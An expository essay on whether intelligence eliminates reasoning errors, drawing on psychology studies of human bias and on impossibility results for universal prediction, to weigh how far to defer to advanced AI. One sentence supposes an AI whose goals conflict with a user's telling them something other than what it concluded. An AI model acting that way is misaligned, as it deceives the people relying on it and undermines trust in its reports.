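# Whether highly intelligent systems are free of reasoning errors, and how far to trust advanced AI judgement

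## What counts as a reasoning error, and three claims about intelligence

People often assume that a sufficiently intelligent mind would make no reasoning mistakes, so others could simply accept its conclusions. This assumption now matters in practice because AI systems outperform most people at many tasks that take careful thought, and people ask them questions whose answers are hard to check. Whether the assumption is true depends first on what counts as a reasoning mistake. Psychologists have studied that for decades with short puzzles, and two of the best known show how precisely a mistake can be defined.

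### Two puzzles

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *b* = 0.05. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used this puzzle as the first item in a three-question test given to 3,428 people, most of them university students.

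Meyer and Frederick returned to the bat-and-ball problem in 2023 with 59 new studies, which Nick Byrd summarises in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. Most people seem to reach the wrong answer, 10 cents, by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. Nearly half of the online participants stuck to that answer even after the experimenters told them it was incorrect.

The other puzzle concerns probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

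That choice breaks the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), which says that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. If 20 of a thousand women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, then at most 20 are feminist bank tellers. The rule holds for any numbers, whether or not the two facts are related. Tversky and Kahneman explain the error by proposing that people judge how well each statement matches the portrait of Linda, and adding feminism improves the match even though it narrows the set of possibilities.

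The wording of the question may account for part of the original 85% error rate, but not all of it. Students might have taken "bank teller", set beside "feminist bank teller", to mean a teller who is not a feminist, and critics have long objected that the experimenters apply a rule of logic without regard to content and context. Tversky and Kahneman tested several such readings. When they changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the conjunction higher. When they asked another group to choose which statement to bet $10 on, without mentioning probability, 56% chose the conjunction, though they guess that betting helped by drawing attention to the cases in which one option pays and the other does not. Training in statistics reduced the error in the rating version of the problem, but 36% of graduate students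 with several statistics courses still made it.

### Being wrong without reasoning badly

In both puzzles, the respondent already has all the facts needed for the right answer. The mistake is a reasoning error because the person fails to form the belief, or make the choice, that those facts support. Several other kinds of mistake look similar from the outside.

Missing information is not a reasoning error. Someone who has read only the description of Linda might put the chance that she is a bank teller at 2%, while someone who has seen her behind the counter might put it at 95%. Both may be reasoning well. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, people with different knowledge must be free to assign different probabilities, and outside games of chance and random sampling, probability theory mostly constrains how a person's probabilities relate to one another. Neither person may think Linda is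 more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Even a superintelligence (a mind far beyond human ability) can lack information. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, gives the example of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, which a superintelligence need not know exactly.

Bad luck can also make a conclusion wrong without any error in reasoning. A forecaster who studies the pressure charts and gives rain an 80% chance has not reasoned badly if the day stays dry, since one such day in five should. A man who predicts a dry day because it is his birthday has reasoned badly even if the day stays dry. People readily accept this distinction but find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a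 painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If the figure of 70 applies to survivors, the man can expect ten more years without the operation and 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 with it, so the decision looks sensible given what the physician knew. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

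Outcomes do provide some evidence about reasoning. Baron and Hershey allow that they can when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, or when a run of similar decisions may reveal the real odds. One failed forecast is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster, human or machine, but a record of a thousand forecasts is much stronger.

Writers on AI risk often use the thought experiment of a paperclip maximizer, an agent that wants nothing except as many paperclips as possible. Arbital evaluates such an agent's strategies by the agent's own preferences, so the agent errs if it adopts a plan when another plan within its reach would yield more paperclips, but not by wanting paperclips. Some moral philosophers would disagree, on the view that a fully rational agent would come to see the goal as worthless. Arbital's narrower definition of error has a clear advantage, because two people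 can agree on whether an error occurred without first agreeing on what is worth wanting.

### Intelligence, rationality and kinds of error

Intelligence is a general ability to learn, solve problems and find ways to reach goals across many kinds of task. A person who quickly learns both chess and bookkeeping shows it. Capability is how well a system performs tasks. It is easier to measure than intelligence, usually as the share of tasks the system completes correctly. For example, a program that solves 95 out of 100 algebra problems is more capable at algebra than one that solves 80.

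Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs, and degrees of belief, that fit the evidence and one another. For example, someone who thinks rain is 70% likely should think a dry day is 30% likely. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given what one believes, as when a traveller who cares only about arriving early takes the train she knows is faster. A very intelligent mind could in principle fail at either, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in people.

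Errors differ in their pattern as well as their number. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, explain the main division with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds too low has a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction in similar cases. A scale that gives a different reading each time the same person steps on it is noisy: its error varies from one attempt to the next with no fixed direction. For repeated estimates of one quantity, the two combine in a simple formula:

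mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance of the noise

A scale that always reads four pounds low has a mean squared error (bias squared plus variance) of 4² + 0 = 16. A scale that reads four pounds low or four pounds high at random, with equal probability, has the same error, 0 + 4² = 16. Averaging 16 independent readings from the second scale reduces the error to 1, but averaging any number of readings from the first leaves it at 16.

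Systematic errors also make predictions possible. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare teams at a shooting range. A spectator can predict roughly where a team's next shot will land if its shots all cluster to the same side of the bull's-eye, but not if they scatter evenly around the centre. However, anyone can measure noise without knowing the right answer, just as they can see the scatter of shots from the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their figures differed by 71% on average, which shows that the estimates were unreliable even without knowing how long the task really took.

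A blind spot is a class of cases in which a reasoner reliably fails without noticing. The bat-and-ball problem is one for many people. Frederick found that people who got it wrong thought it was easier than people who got it right did. Those who gave the wrong answer, 10 cents, guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62%.

A reasoner who doubts the answers that are likely to be wrong can at least ask for help, which is why calibration is useful. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the reasoner is right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of the 100 days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. She can be well calibrated and still be wrong often, as long as her stated confidence allows for it.

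### Language models and reasoning models

Much of the evidence about machine reasoning comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make them. Developers expose a network of simple connected units to an immense quantity of text, rather than writing out rules for the program to follow. The network's task is typically to predict what comes next, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve it. A later stage of training rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, using people's preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, automatic checks of correctness. Nobody has to program the conjunction rule into a model, so a model that follows the rule has learned it from examples.

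A reasoning model has further training to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without the extra steps answered "sugar cube" and explained that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning system went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans as the best fit. The extra steps take more computing power and can become irrelevant or repetitive.

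### Three claims

The assumption that a highly intelligent system can be relied on contains three claims, which people easily confuse. The strongest is that such a system makes no reasoning errors. The second is that it makes some errors, but none that people could predict. Arbital calls the corresponding property of a system's estimates "epistemic efficiency" and defines it relative to a given observer and domain. The weakest claim is that the system errs less often than people do.

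The modest claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a system and a group of people answer the same 1,000 questions. The people get 100 wrong, missing a tenth of each kind of question. The system gets ten wrong, and all ten ask for the number of days between two dates on either side of 29 February. It always leaves out the leap day. The system errs a tenth as often as the people, but it still errs, and anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict which questions it will miss and that its answer will be one day short.

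Real systems have shown a similar unevenness, which Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" capability. In 2025 specialised reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist, while leading systems still had trouble reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

The claim "fewer errors than people" is also incomplete unless it specifies which people and which questions. If 200 of every 1,000 questions involved a leap day, the same imaginary system would make 200 errors, while the people would make 100.

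Each claim would justify a different degree of deference, which means adopting a judgement because of who made it rather than because one has checked the reasons. If a system made no reasoning errors, a person who found an apparent flaw in its argument should conclude that they had misread it. The system's conclusions could still be false because it lacked information, and if its goals conflicted with the person's, it might tell them something other than what it had concluded.

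Suppose instead that nobody could predict the system's errors. Overruling it on a particular question would then be a poor bet, since the person would have no reliable way to tell when it was wrong. It would still make sense to keep important decisions reversible, because some of its answers would be mistaken.

If we know only that the system errs less often than people, it is a good default but a poor final authority. In the leap-day example, giving the ten date questions to people, who get nine in ten right, would cut the expected number of errors from ten to one. But that requires knowing where the system is weak, which a single figure for overall accuracy does not show.

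## Intelligence and rationality in people

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence for reasoning errors, but psychologists have given reasoning puzzles to thousands of people whose intelligence they also measured. If intelligence eliminated reasoning errors, the errors should at least become less common among the most intelligent people. Some errors do become less common as intelligence rises, but the rate of others hardly changes.

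The studies measure cognitive ability with intelligence tests or close substitutes, such as the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They report most results as correlations (*r*), which range from −1 to 1. The square of *r* is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so *r* = .20 means 4% and *r* = .54 means 29%. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, 56% of the more intelligent half of people are also in the more rational half when *r* = .20, and 68% when *r* = .54, compared with 50% by chance.

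### Which errors ability reduces

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many well-known biases showed no correlation with cognitive ability. These included the conjunction effect (the error in the Linda problem), framing effects, where a choice changes with the wording (a patient accepts an operation that 90% survive but refuses one that kills 10%), and anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. They also included outcome bias, sunk-cost effects and myside bias, which is the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes or wants.

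In a further experiment, more able people were better at avoiding four other errors. One was belief bias, or judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. An example is the argument that if everything people smoke is healthy, and people smoke cigarettes, then cigarettes are healthy. The argument is valid despite its absurd first premise, but many people reject it because they know cigarettes are harmful.

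Denominator neglect is the tendency to focus on the number of winning cases and ignore the total. In the usual test, which an online glossary describes under *denominator neglect*, people choose between drawing a marble from a tray of 10 or a tray of 100. If the small tray holds one winning marble and the large tray holds eight, the small tray gives the better chance of winning, at 10% against 8%, but the large tray can seem better because it holds more winning marbles.

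More intelligent people were also less prone to probability matching, which means predicting each outcome about as often as it occurs. If a die has four red faces and two green ones, the best strategy is to bet on red every time, which wins two-thirds of the time on average. Many people instead bet on red for about two-thirds of the rolls and on green for the rest, which lowers their expected success rate to (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9.

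The last of the four was the card selection task. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and people must test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They must turn over A and 7, because only an A paired with an odd number can break the rule. People tend to pick A and 4, which match the A and the even number mentioned in the rule. Nearly everyone finds the task hard. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found that people solved only 6% of the abstract versions, even when told to choose exactly two cards.

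How experimenters present a problem affects whether intelligence appears to matter. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both versions of a question. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one, and the bias shows up only when the experimenter compares the groups. Someone who reads "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" side by side has a hint that the relation between them matters, which someone who rates only one of them does not get. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, report that conjunction, framing, anchoring and outcome effects are largely independent of intelligence, but they limit this finding to between-subjects designs.

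Two later studies happen to show the contrast for the conjunction error. Burgoyne and colleagues showed each participant both statements, and scores on seven such problems correlated between .27 and .40 with three tests of abstract reasoning. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, split 404 adults into two groups that answered different versions. The average ratings were 43.8 and 29.3, a clear conjunction effect, and the gap did not shrink detectably among more able people. The studies also used different participants and problems, so the design may not explain the whole contrast.

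The between-subjects result has a statistical weakness. Because each participant sees only one version, researchers can't measure an individual's bias and can only test whether the gap between the two groups is smaller among more intelligent people. Detecting such a change takes a much larger sample than detecting the gap itself, so some studies that found no relation may have missed a small one. But this design is closer to ordinary life. A patient usually hears either the survival rate or the death rate, without being told that the other wording might have led to a different choice.

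### Having the rule, noticing and overriding

Stanovich and West explain the pattern with a dual-process theory of thinking. In the version Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend, fast, automatic processes supply a default answer, which stands unless slower, effortful reasoning intervenes. Three things have to go right for the intervention to produce a correct answer.

To avoid a reasoning error, a person must know the relevant rule. Stanovich and West give the example of a virus that infects one person in 1,000, and a test that detects every case but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. When people are asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the virus, the most common answer is 95%. The correct answer is about 2%. Out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 of the other 999 test positive by mistake, so the chance is 1 in 51. Someone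 who never learned to count the healthy people who test positive cannot work out the right answer just by being careful.

Next, the reasoner must notice that the rule applies. Almost every university student can do the arithmetic in the bat-and-ball problem, but the question gives no sign that the first answer that comes to mind needs checking. Stanovich and West point out that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong.

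Finally, the reasoner must suppress the first impression long enough to finish the correct reasoning. In the cigarette argument, this means treating a premise as true while knowing it is false. Psychologists call this decoupling, and it uses working memory and attention.

Intelligence helps mainly with this last step. In studies of belief bias, experimenters usually tell people to assume that the premises are true, so everyone knows that an override is necessary, and people differ in how well they can sustain it. Similarly, people taking an intelligence test know that each item is a problem to solve, and few items have an easy, tempting wrong answer. The tests are therefore a poor measure of whether a person notices, unprompted, that a problem needs more thought. Stanovich coined the word *dysrationalia*, by analogy with dyslexia, for the inability to think and act rationally despite adequate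 intelligence.

Frederick's three-question Cognitive Reflection Test comes closer to measuring whether people check their first answer, because each question has a tempting wrong one. *Cognitive Abilities and Behavioral Biases* (2008) found that people with higher scores made fewer conjunction errors, were less overconfident and were better at updating probabilities from new evidence, but were no less prone to anchoring. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* found that higher scorers also showed less belief bias and less denominator neglect. However, the test doesn't separate the inclination to check from skill at arithmetic.

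Some evidence for the account comes from tests of attention control, the ability to keep to a goal when an automatic response conflicts with it. In one such test, a distracting mark flashes on one side of a screen and people have to look at the other side. Burgoyne and colleagues found that attention control correlated .49 with performance on rationality problems. Abstract reasoning ability correlated .56 with performance, but this fell to .32 after they accounted for attention control. Resisting a first impression therefore seems to be part of how intelligence helps people solve these problems, though not all of it.

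The three steps are less separate than they sound. Intelligent people tend to learn more rules, so intelligence should help with the first step as well. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite 2018 work by Thompson, Pennycook and others, in which people with higher ability more often gave the correct answer as their immediate response. Someone who has practised probability for years may no longer have a wrong first impression to override.

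### Opinions and self-assessment

If able people often fail to notice when an override is necessary, the failure should be clearest where nothing prompts them, such as when they think about their own opinions. Myside bias is the best studied case. Stanovich and West told one group of students that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. 78.4% of them favoured a ban. Another group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car for which it was true, and was asked whether Germany should ban the Explorer. Only 51.4% said yes.

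Students above the median in ability showed the same 27-point gap as students below it. Part of the gap may not be bias, since an American might hesitate to tell Germany what to ban. But both groups had the same reason to hesitate, so this would not hide greater even-handedness among the more able students.

The same two researchers also asked a large group of students about issues in which their habits or loyalties gave them a stake. Smokers were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, heavier drinkers saw less health risk in alcohol, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer. The researchers found a myside bias on 15 policy positions, and it was no smaller among the more able students than among the less able on any of them.

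Paul Klaczynski and colleagues gave people descriptions of flawed experiments, some with conclusions that suited their opinions and some with conclusions that did not. People with higher verbal ability wrote better critiques of both kinds, but they were just as biased as everyone else, judging the experiments with unwelcome conclusions more harshly. David Perkins and colleagues had earlier asked people to list arguments on an issue. More intelligent people produced more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less related to how many arguments they produced against their own side. A listener could therefore easily mistake a more intelligent advocate's better case for a more balanced one.

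Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to look harder at a study that contradicts it, just as a chemist would recheck a reading that put the boiling point of water at 60 °C. The studies show that people examine evidence against their beliefs more closely than evidence for them, but only some of the studies rule out the possibility that this difference is justified.

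West, Meserve and Stanovich tested in 2012 whether intelligence makes people more aware of their own biases. They studied the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in others more readily than in oneself, by describing a bias to students and asking how likely they and the average student at their university were to commit it. More able students rated their own likelihood slightly further below the average student's. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, gives correlations from .096 to .260 between an overall blind spot score and four measures of ability and thinking style.

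Several people in that discussion objected that an able person who claims to be less biased than average may be right. West and colleagues had anticipated this objection, so they chose biases that earlier work had found to be unrelated to ability and tested the same students on them. One commenter replied that the tests used only one or two questions per bias, and that even so, students with higher SAT scores did better on three of the nine questions. The data therefore support the paper's title, *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, better than they support the popular version of the finding, that clever people are more biased.

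Replications have confirmed that people tend to see themselves as less biased than others, but their results differ on how this blind spot relates to cognitive ability. Scopelliti and colleagues found in 2015 that it had no relation to verbal SAT scores and a small negative one to mathematics scores. Both they and West's team used SAT scores that students reported themselves. Mandel and colleagues instead gave people an ability test, and found a positive correlation between ability and the blind spot (*r* = .20) in each of two experiments, with 653 and 404 adults. On a seven-point scale, participants in the first experiment rated their own susceptibility to bias at 4.20 on average and other people's at 4.73.

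The two experiments agree less well than their matching correlations suggest. In the first, more able people gave themselves lower bias ratings than other participants did, but rated others about the same. In the second, they gave others higher ratings, but rated themselves about the same. Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the blind spot comes from the questions. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias before they rate the average respondent, so that rating may just repeat what the experimenter told them. The description gives them no definite information about themselves. This would explain why, in the first experiment, 74% of people gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, while only 50% gave themselves one. It would not mean that able people are better at seeing their own biases, and the second experiment gives little sign that they are.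 For five of the six biases, people who claimed to be less biased than others by a larger margin were no less biased when tested.

Experience does not obviously help either. In *Biases in ecological research*, scientists judged the risk of bias to be much lower in their own studies than in other people's, and the difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists. The survey cannot rule out that senior scientists' studies really are less biased.

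### The case for a closer link

Studies that combine several tasks, including some from Stanovich's own group, find a much stronger connection between intelligence and rationality than studies of single biases do. Taken alone, the single-bias studies suggest that the two have little to do with each other.

Burgoyne and colleagues tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the city of Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. They took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. The researchers then estimated latent variables, which capture what several tests have in common and leave out the random error in each. The correlation between general intelligence and rationality was .54. A model that treated the two as the same thing fitted the data significantly worse, and the rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the influence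 of general intelligence.

The same paper lists similar figures from other sets of tests. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff found in 2007 that decision-making competence correlated .61 with a standard test of abstract reasoning and .50 with reading comprehension. An early rationality composite by Stanovich and West correlated .53 with SAT scores. The largest figure comes from the 20-subtest test that Stanovich, West and Toplak published in 2016. Its total score correlated .695 with a short ability test of vocabulary and analogies, so the two shared almost half their variation.

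For single tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning, by contrast, Stanovich and West report correlations of about .20 to .35. Part of the difference comes from noise in the tests, which lowers the measured correlations. A test's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in its scores that is not noise. The expected measured correlation between two tests is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Burgoyne and colleagues report reliabilities between .44 and .69 for their rationality tasks and between .72 and .91 for their ability tests. With reliabilities of .46 and .81, a true correlation of .54 would appear as .54 × √(.46 × .81) = .33. Measuring a bias with a single question adds even more noise. *Overemphasized “g”*, a review of research on intelligence, therefore argues that measures of bias should meet the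 same reliability standards as intelligence tests before anyone treats rationality as a separate ability.

Student samples also make the correlation look weaker than it is in the general population. Universities select applicants for ability, so their students differ less in ability than people in general do. If ability varied half as much among students as in the population, a correlation of .54 would shrink to about .31. Stanovich and West accept both points but answer that, even after correcting for them, the correlations are low enough to allow large gaps between a person's intelligence and rationality. Burgoyne's result supports this answer. It comes from a mixed sample and a method that removes random error, and 71% of the variation in rationality is still not shared with intelligence.

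That 71% depends on what the rationality tasks measure, though. The common factor in Burgoyne's study mostly reflected probability problems. It accounted for 74% of the variation on conjunction problems but only 11% on the card task. A fourth task asked for probabilities like the one in the virus example. On this task, people who did well on everything else gave answers further from the supposedly correct ones, and the researchers left it out of the factor. They suspect the questions were at fault, because some didn't state how often the test gave a false positive.

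In another task, people read about Kurt, who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and judged whether he was more likely to live in a condo or a farmhouse. They were told that farmhouse residents far outnumbered condo residents in the sample. The official answer was the farmhouse. Burgoyne and colleagues worked out that a sensible person could consider the two about equally likely, because the description raises the odds of a condo by roughly as much as the sample numbers lower them. Intelligent people may therefore sometimes appear irrational because they disagree with a debatable official answer.

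Some of the biases listed as unrelated to ability may be related to it. Mandel and colleagues tested three of them in a between-subjects design. The conjunction error again showed no relation to ability, but outcome bias and anchoring both shrank as ability rose. The anchoring result was barely statistically significant, and it conflicts with the finding in *Cognitive Abilities and Behavioral Biases*.

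The evidence supports a moderate link between intelligence and rationality. More intelligent people make fewer reasoning errors overall, especially on probability problems that show them everything they need to compare. The link is weaker for errors that people get no cue to look for, and close to zero for myside bias among students. Psychologists have less evidence about what else explains differences in rationality. A natural candidate is thinking disposition, meaning how inclined someone is to reflect and to consider opposing views. But in one study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, a measure of such dispositions explained only 3% of the variation in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained.

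### Numeracy and politics

Ability may make some biases worse by making people better at defending what they already think. The best known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a paper that Dan Kahan and colleagues first circulated in 2013. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it implied. In one version, the results concerned a skin cream. Among patients who used it, the rash improved in 223 and got worse in 75. Among patients who did not, it improved in 107 and got worse in 21. Patients did better without the cream, since 84% of them improved, against 75% of those who used it. The cream nonetheless looks effective because 223 is the largest number in the table.

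Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. People who were more numerate, or better at working with numbers, usually did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. In terms of Stanovich's three steps, they check the percentages only when their first impression is unwelcome.

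The claim that numeracy makes political bias worse is doubtful, because the central finding has not held up well. Kahan and Peters reported a successful replication in 2017, but Persson and colleagues, who fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, did not find the pattern in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand also reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning, in a large sample drawn to represent the American population. These null results fit the more modest claim that numeracy fails to remove political bias. Stanovich and West likewise found that intelligence does not remove myside bias.

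### From people to other minds

The human evidence is enough to reject a general law that intelligence frees a reasoner from errors, because such a law would have to hold for people too. Highly intelligent people make systematic errors, often in a direction that an observer can predict. For example, someone who knows that a gifted lawyer smokes can guess how harmful the lawyer will judge second-hand smoke to be.

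Estimating the error rate of a different kind of mind from these studies is much harder. The correlations describe differences between members of one species, whose brains all work in roughly the same way. Similarly, a weak correlation between leg length and speed among human runners could not be used to predict how fast a horse can run. If the relation in Burgoyne's study is a straight line, a person three standard deviations above average in intelligence, about one in 740, should be about 1.6 standard deviations above average in rationality, with only a 3% chance of falling below the average. But nobody has data on minds far beyond the human range, where the line might bend in either direction.

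The causes of error may also differ between people and machines. People skip checks partly because checking is tiring, and lose track of arguments partly because working memory is small. A machine that can keep a long document available and easily recheck every step has less reason to get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. Myside bias in people may come largely from pride and group loyalty, which a machine could lack. But a machine could also pick up the same habits from human writing without having those motives, and only experiments on actual systems can show whether it does.

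Stanovich's three steps are still useful for designing those experiments, because any reasoner can lack a rule, fail to notice that it applies, or stop following it partway through. The human studies suggest testing the second step without warning the system. If a system avoids the conjunction error when both statements appear together in an obvious puzzle, it should also be asked to rate each statement in a separate conversation, during other work.

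## Errors that no reasoner can avoid

Studies of people cannot settle whether some other kind of mind could avoid reasoning errors altogether. A mathematical proof about every possible method of learning can go further than they do, because it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Several such proofs count against the strongest of the three claims, that a sufficiently intelligent system would make no errors. They concern predicting the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s. This simple task is broader than it looks, because a computer can store almost any record of observations as such a sequence.

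### A sequence that defeats its predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that there could be no cleverest possible learning machine. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a fixed formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2019) presents the argument as a conflict between two demands. A predictor should eventually learn to predict any computable pattern, meaning any sequence that a computer program could write out. It should also be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it.

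No predictor can meet both demands. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always adding the bit that the predictor considers less likely, or a 1 if there is a tie. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to use as an example. After *n* bits, of which *r* were 1s, it assigns a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next bit being a 1.

| Bits so far | Forecast probability of a 1 | Bit added |
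|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 2/4 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 3/6 | 1 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

The sequence follows an obvious pattern, alternating between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule counts the 1s but ignores their order, so it never gives the correct next bit more than a 50% chance, however long the sequence runs.

Suppose the predictor is improved so that whenever the last four bits alternate, it gives a 90% chance that the alternation will continue. After 1010 it predicts a 1, so the builder adds a 0 and the sequence becomes 10100. Any further improvement would change the sequence again, but the predictor would still fail, because the builder only needs to be able to compute its forecasts. The sequence is also computable, since a program can generate it by running the predictor and printing the opposite of each forecast.

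This failure is neither clearly a reasoning error nor clearly the result of missing information. Any finite run of bits has infinitely many possible continuations, so each wrong forecast, taken alone, could be reasonable. But the predictor receives every bit and still keeps failing forever, never finding a pattern that another predictor could follow perfectly from the same data.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem because they keep proposing new theories and rely at each point on the first proposal that still fits the data. Sterkenburg answers that this method has the same problem as Carnap's. It finds the right theory only if somebody proposes it. If a definite procedure generates the proposals, that procedure and the rule for choosing among them together form one computable predictor, which has its own defeating sequence.

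### Solomonoff induction

The best known attempt at a universal predictor is Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal to consider all computable hypotheses at once. The predictor gives every hypothesis a starting weight, with more for simpler ones, meaning those with shorter programs. It then forecasts with the weighted average and shifts weight towards hypotheses that forecast well. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that this solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

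Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a strong guarantee for this idea. Each forecast receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a forecast of 50% adds one point and a forecast of 25% adds two. The weighted average's total penalty is never more than −log₂ *w* points above that of a hypothesis with starting weight *w*. If the weight was 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 points, even over a billion forecasts. This holds because the average gives any sequence at least *w* times the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

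No program can compute this average. It would have to list all the computable hypotheses, but some candidate programs run forever without producing a forecast, and no general method can identify them. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous, widened the class to include hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The program's estimates never fall, but it may be impossible to tell how far they still have to rise. Unlike the class of computable hypotheses, this wider class contains a weighted average of all its members.

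The solution fails at the last step. A forecast is the probability of the sequence with the new bit added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far. If the estimates of both probabilities keep rising, their ratio may still rise or fall.

Sterkenburg shows that no cleverer calculation could get around this. If a program could approach the forecasts themselves from below, we could feed the predictor 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 passed 50%, which must happen eventually if the predictor learns every computable pattern. We could then add a 0, return to 1s until the estimate passed 50% again, add another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give the wrong digit a probability above 50% infinitely often, so it wouldn't learn every computable pattern after all.

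Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, but no machine can carry it out. Its advocates treat it as an ideal that real systems can approximate, for example by limiting the number of steps each program may run. Sterkenburg is sceptical because every computable approximation loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. With a suitable choice of programming language and step limit, any working predictor counts as an approximation, so the ideal gives little guidance on which approximation to prefer.

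### No free lunch

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows that every method of prediction, computable or not, fails on far more infinite sequences than it succeeds on. Success here means that the method eventually stops making mistakes. From that point on, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each success corresponds to some finite beginning. The finite beginnings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many infinite sequences to number in this way, so the method must fail on almost all of them.

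A more lenient standard allows mistakes to continue as long as they become vanishingly rare. Each method then succeeds on far more sequences, but Belot proves that these sequences are still negligible in a sense that can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence, and one of them wants the method to succeed. The other can always make it fail. On each turn, she adds bits that the method gets wrong until at least half of its predictions so far are mistakes, so mistakes never become rare.

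There is also no best prediction method. Reversing every prediction of a method produces an "evil twin", which succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. If learning a sequence means eventually making no more mistakes on it, then for any method there is another that learns every sequence the first one does and others too.

David Wolpert's older no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learners are equally accurate on new cases when averaged over all possible answers. Suppose a learner must label two new cases as 0 or 1, and all four possible answers (00, 01, 10 and 11) are equally likely. A guess of 00 gets two, one, one and none right, an average of one. Every other guess has the same average, so whatever the learner learned from earlier cases makes no difference.

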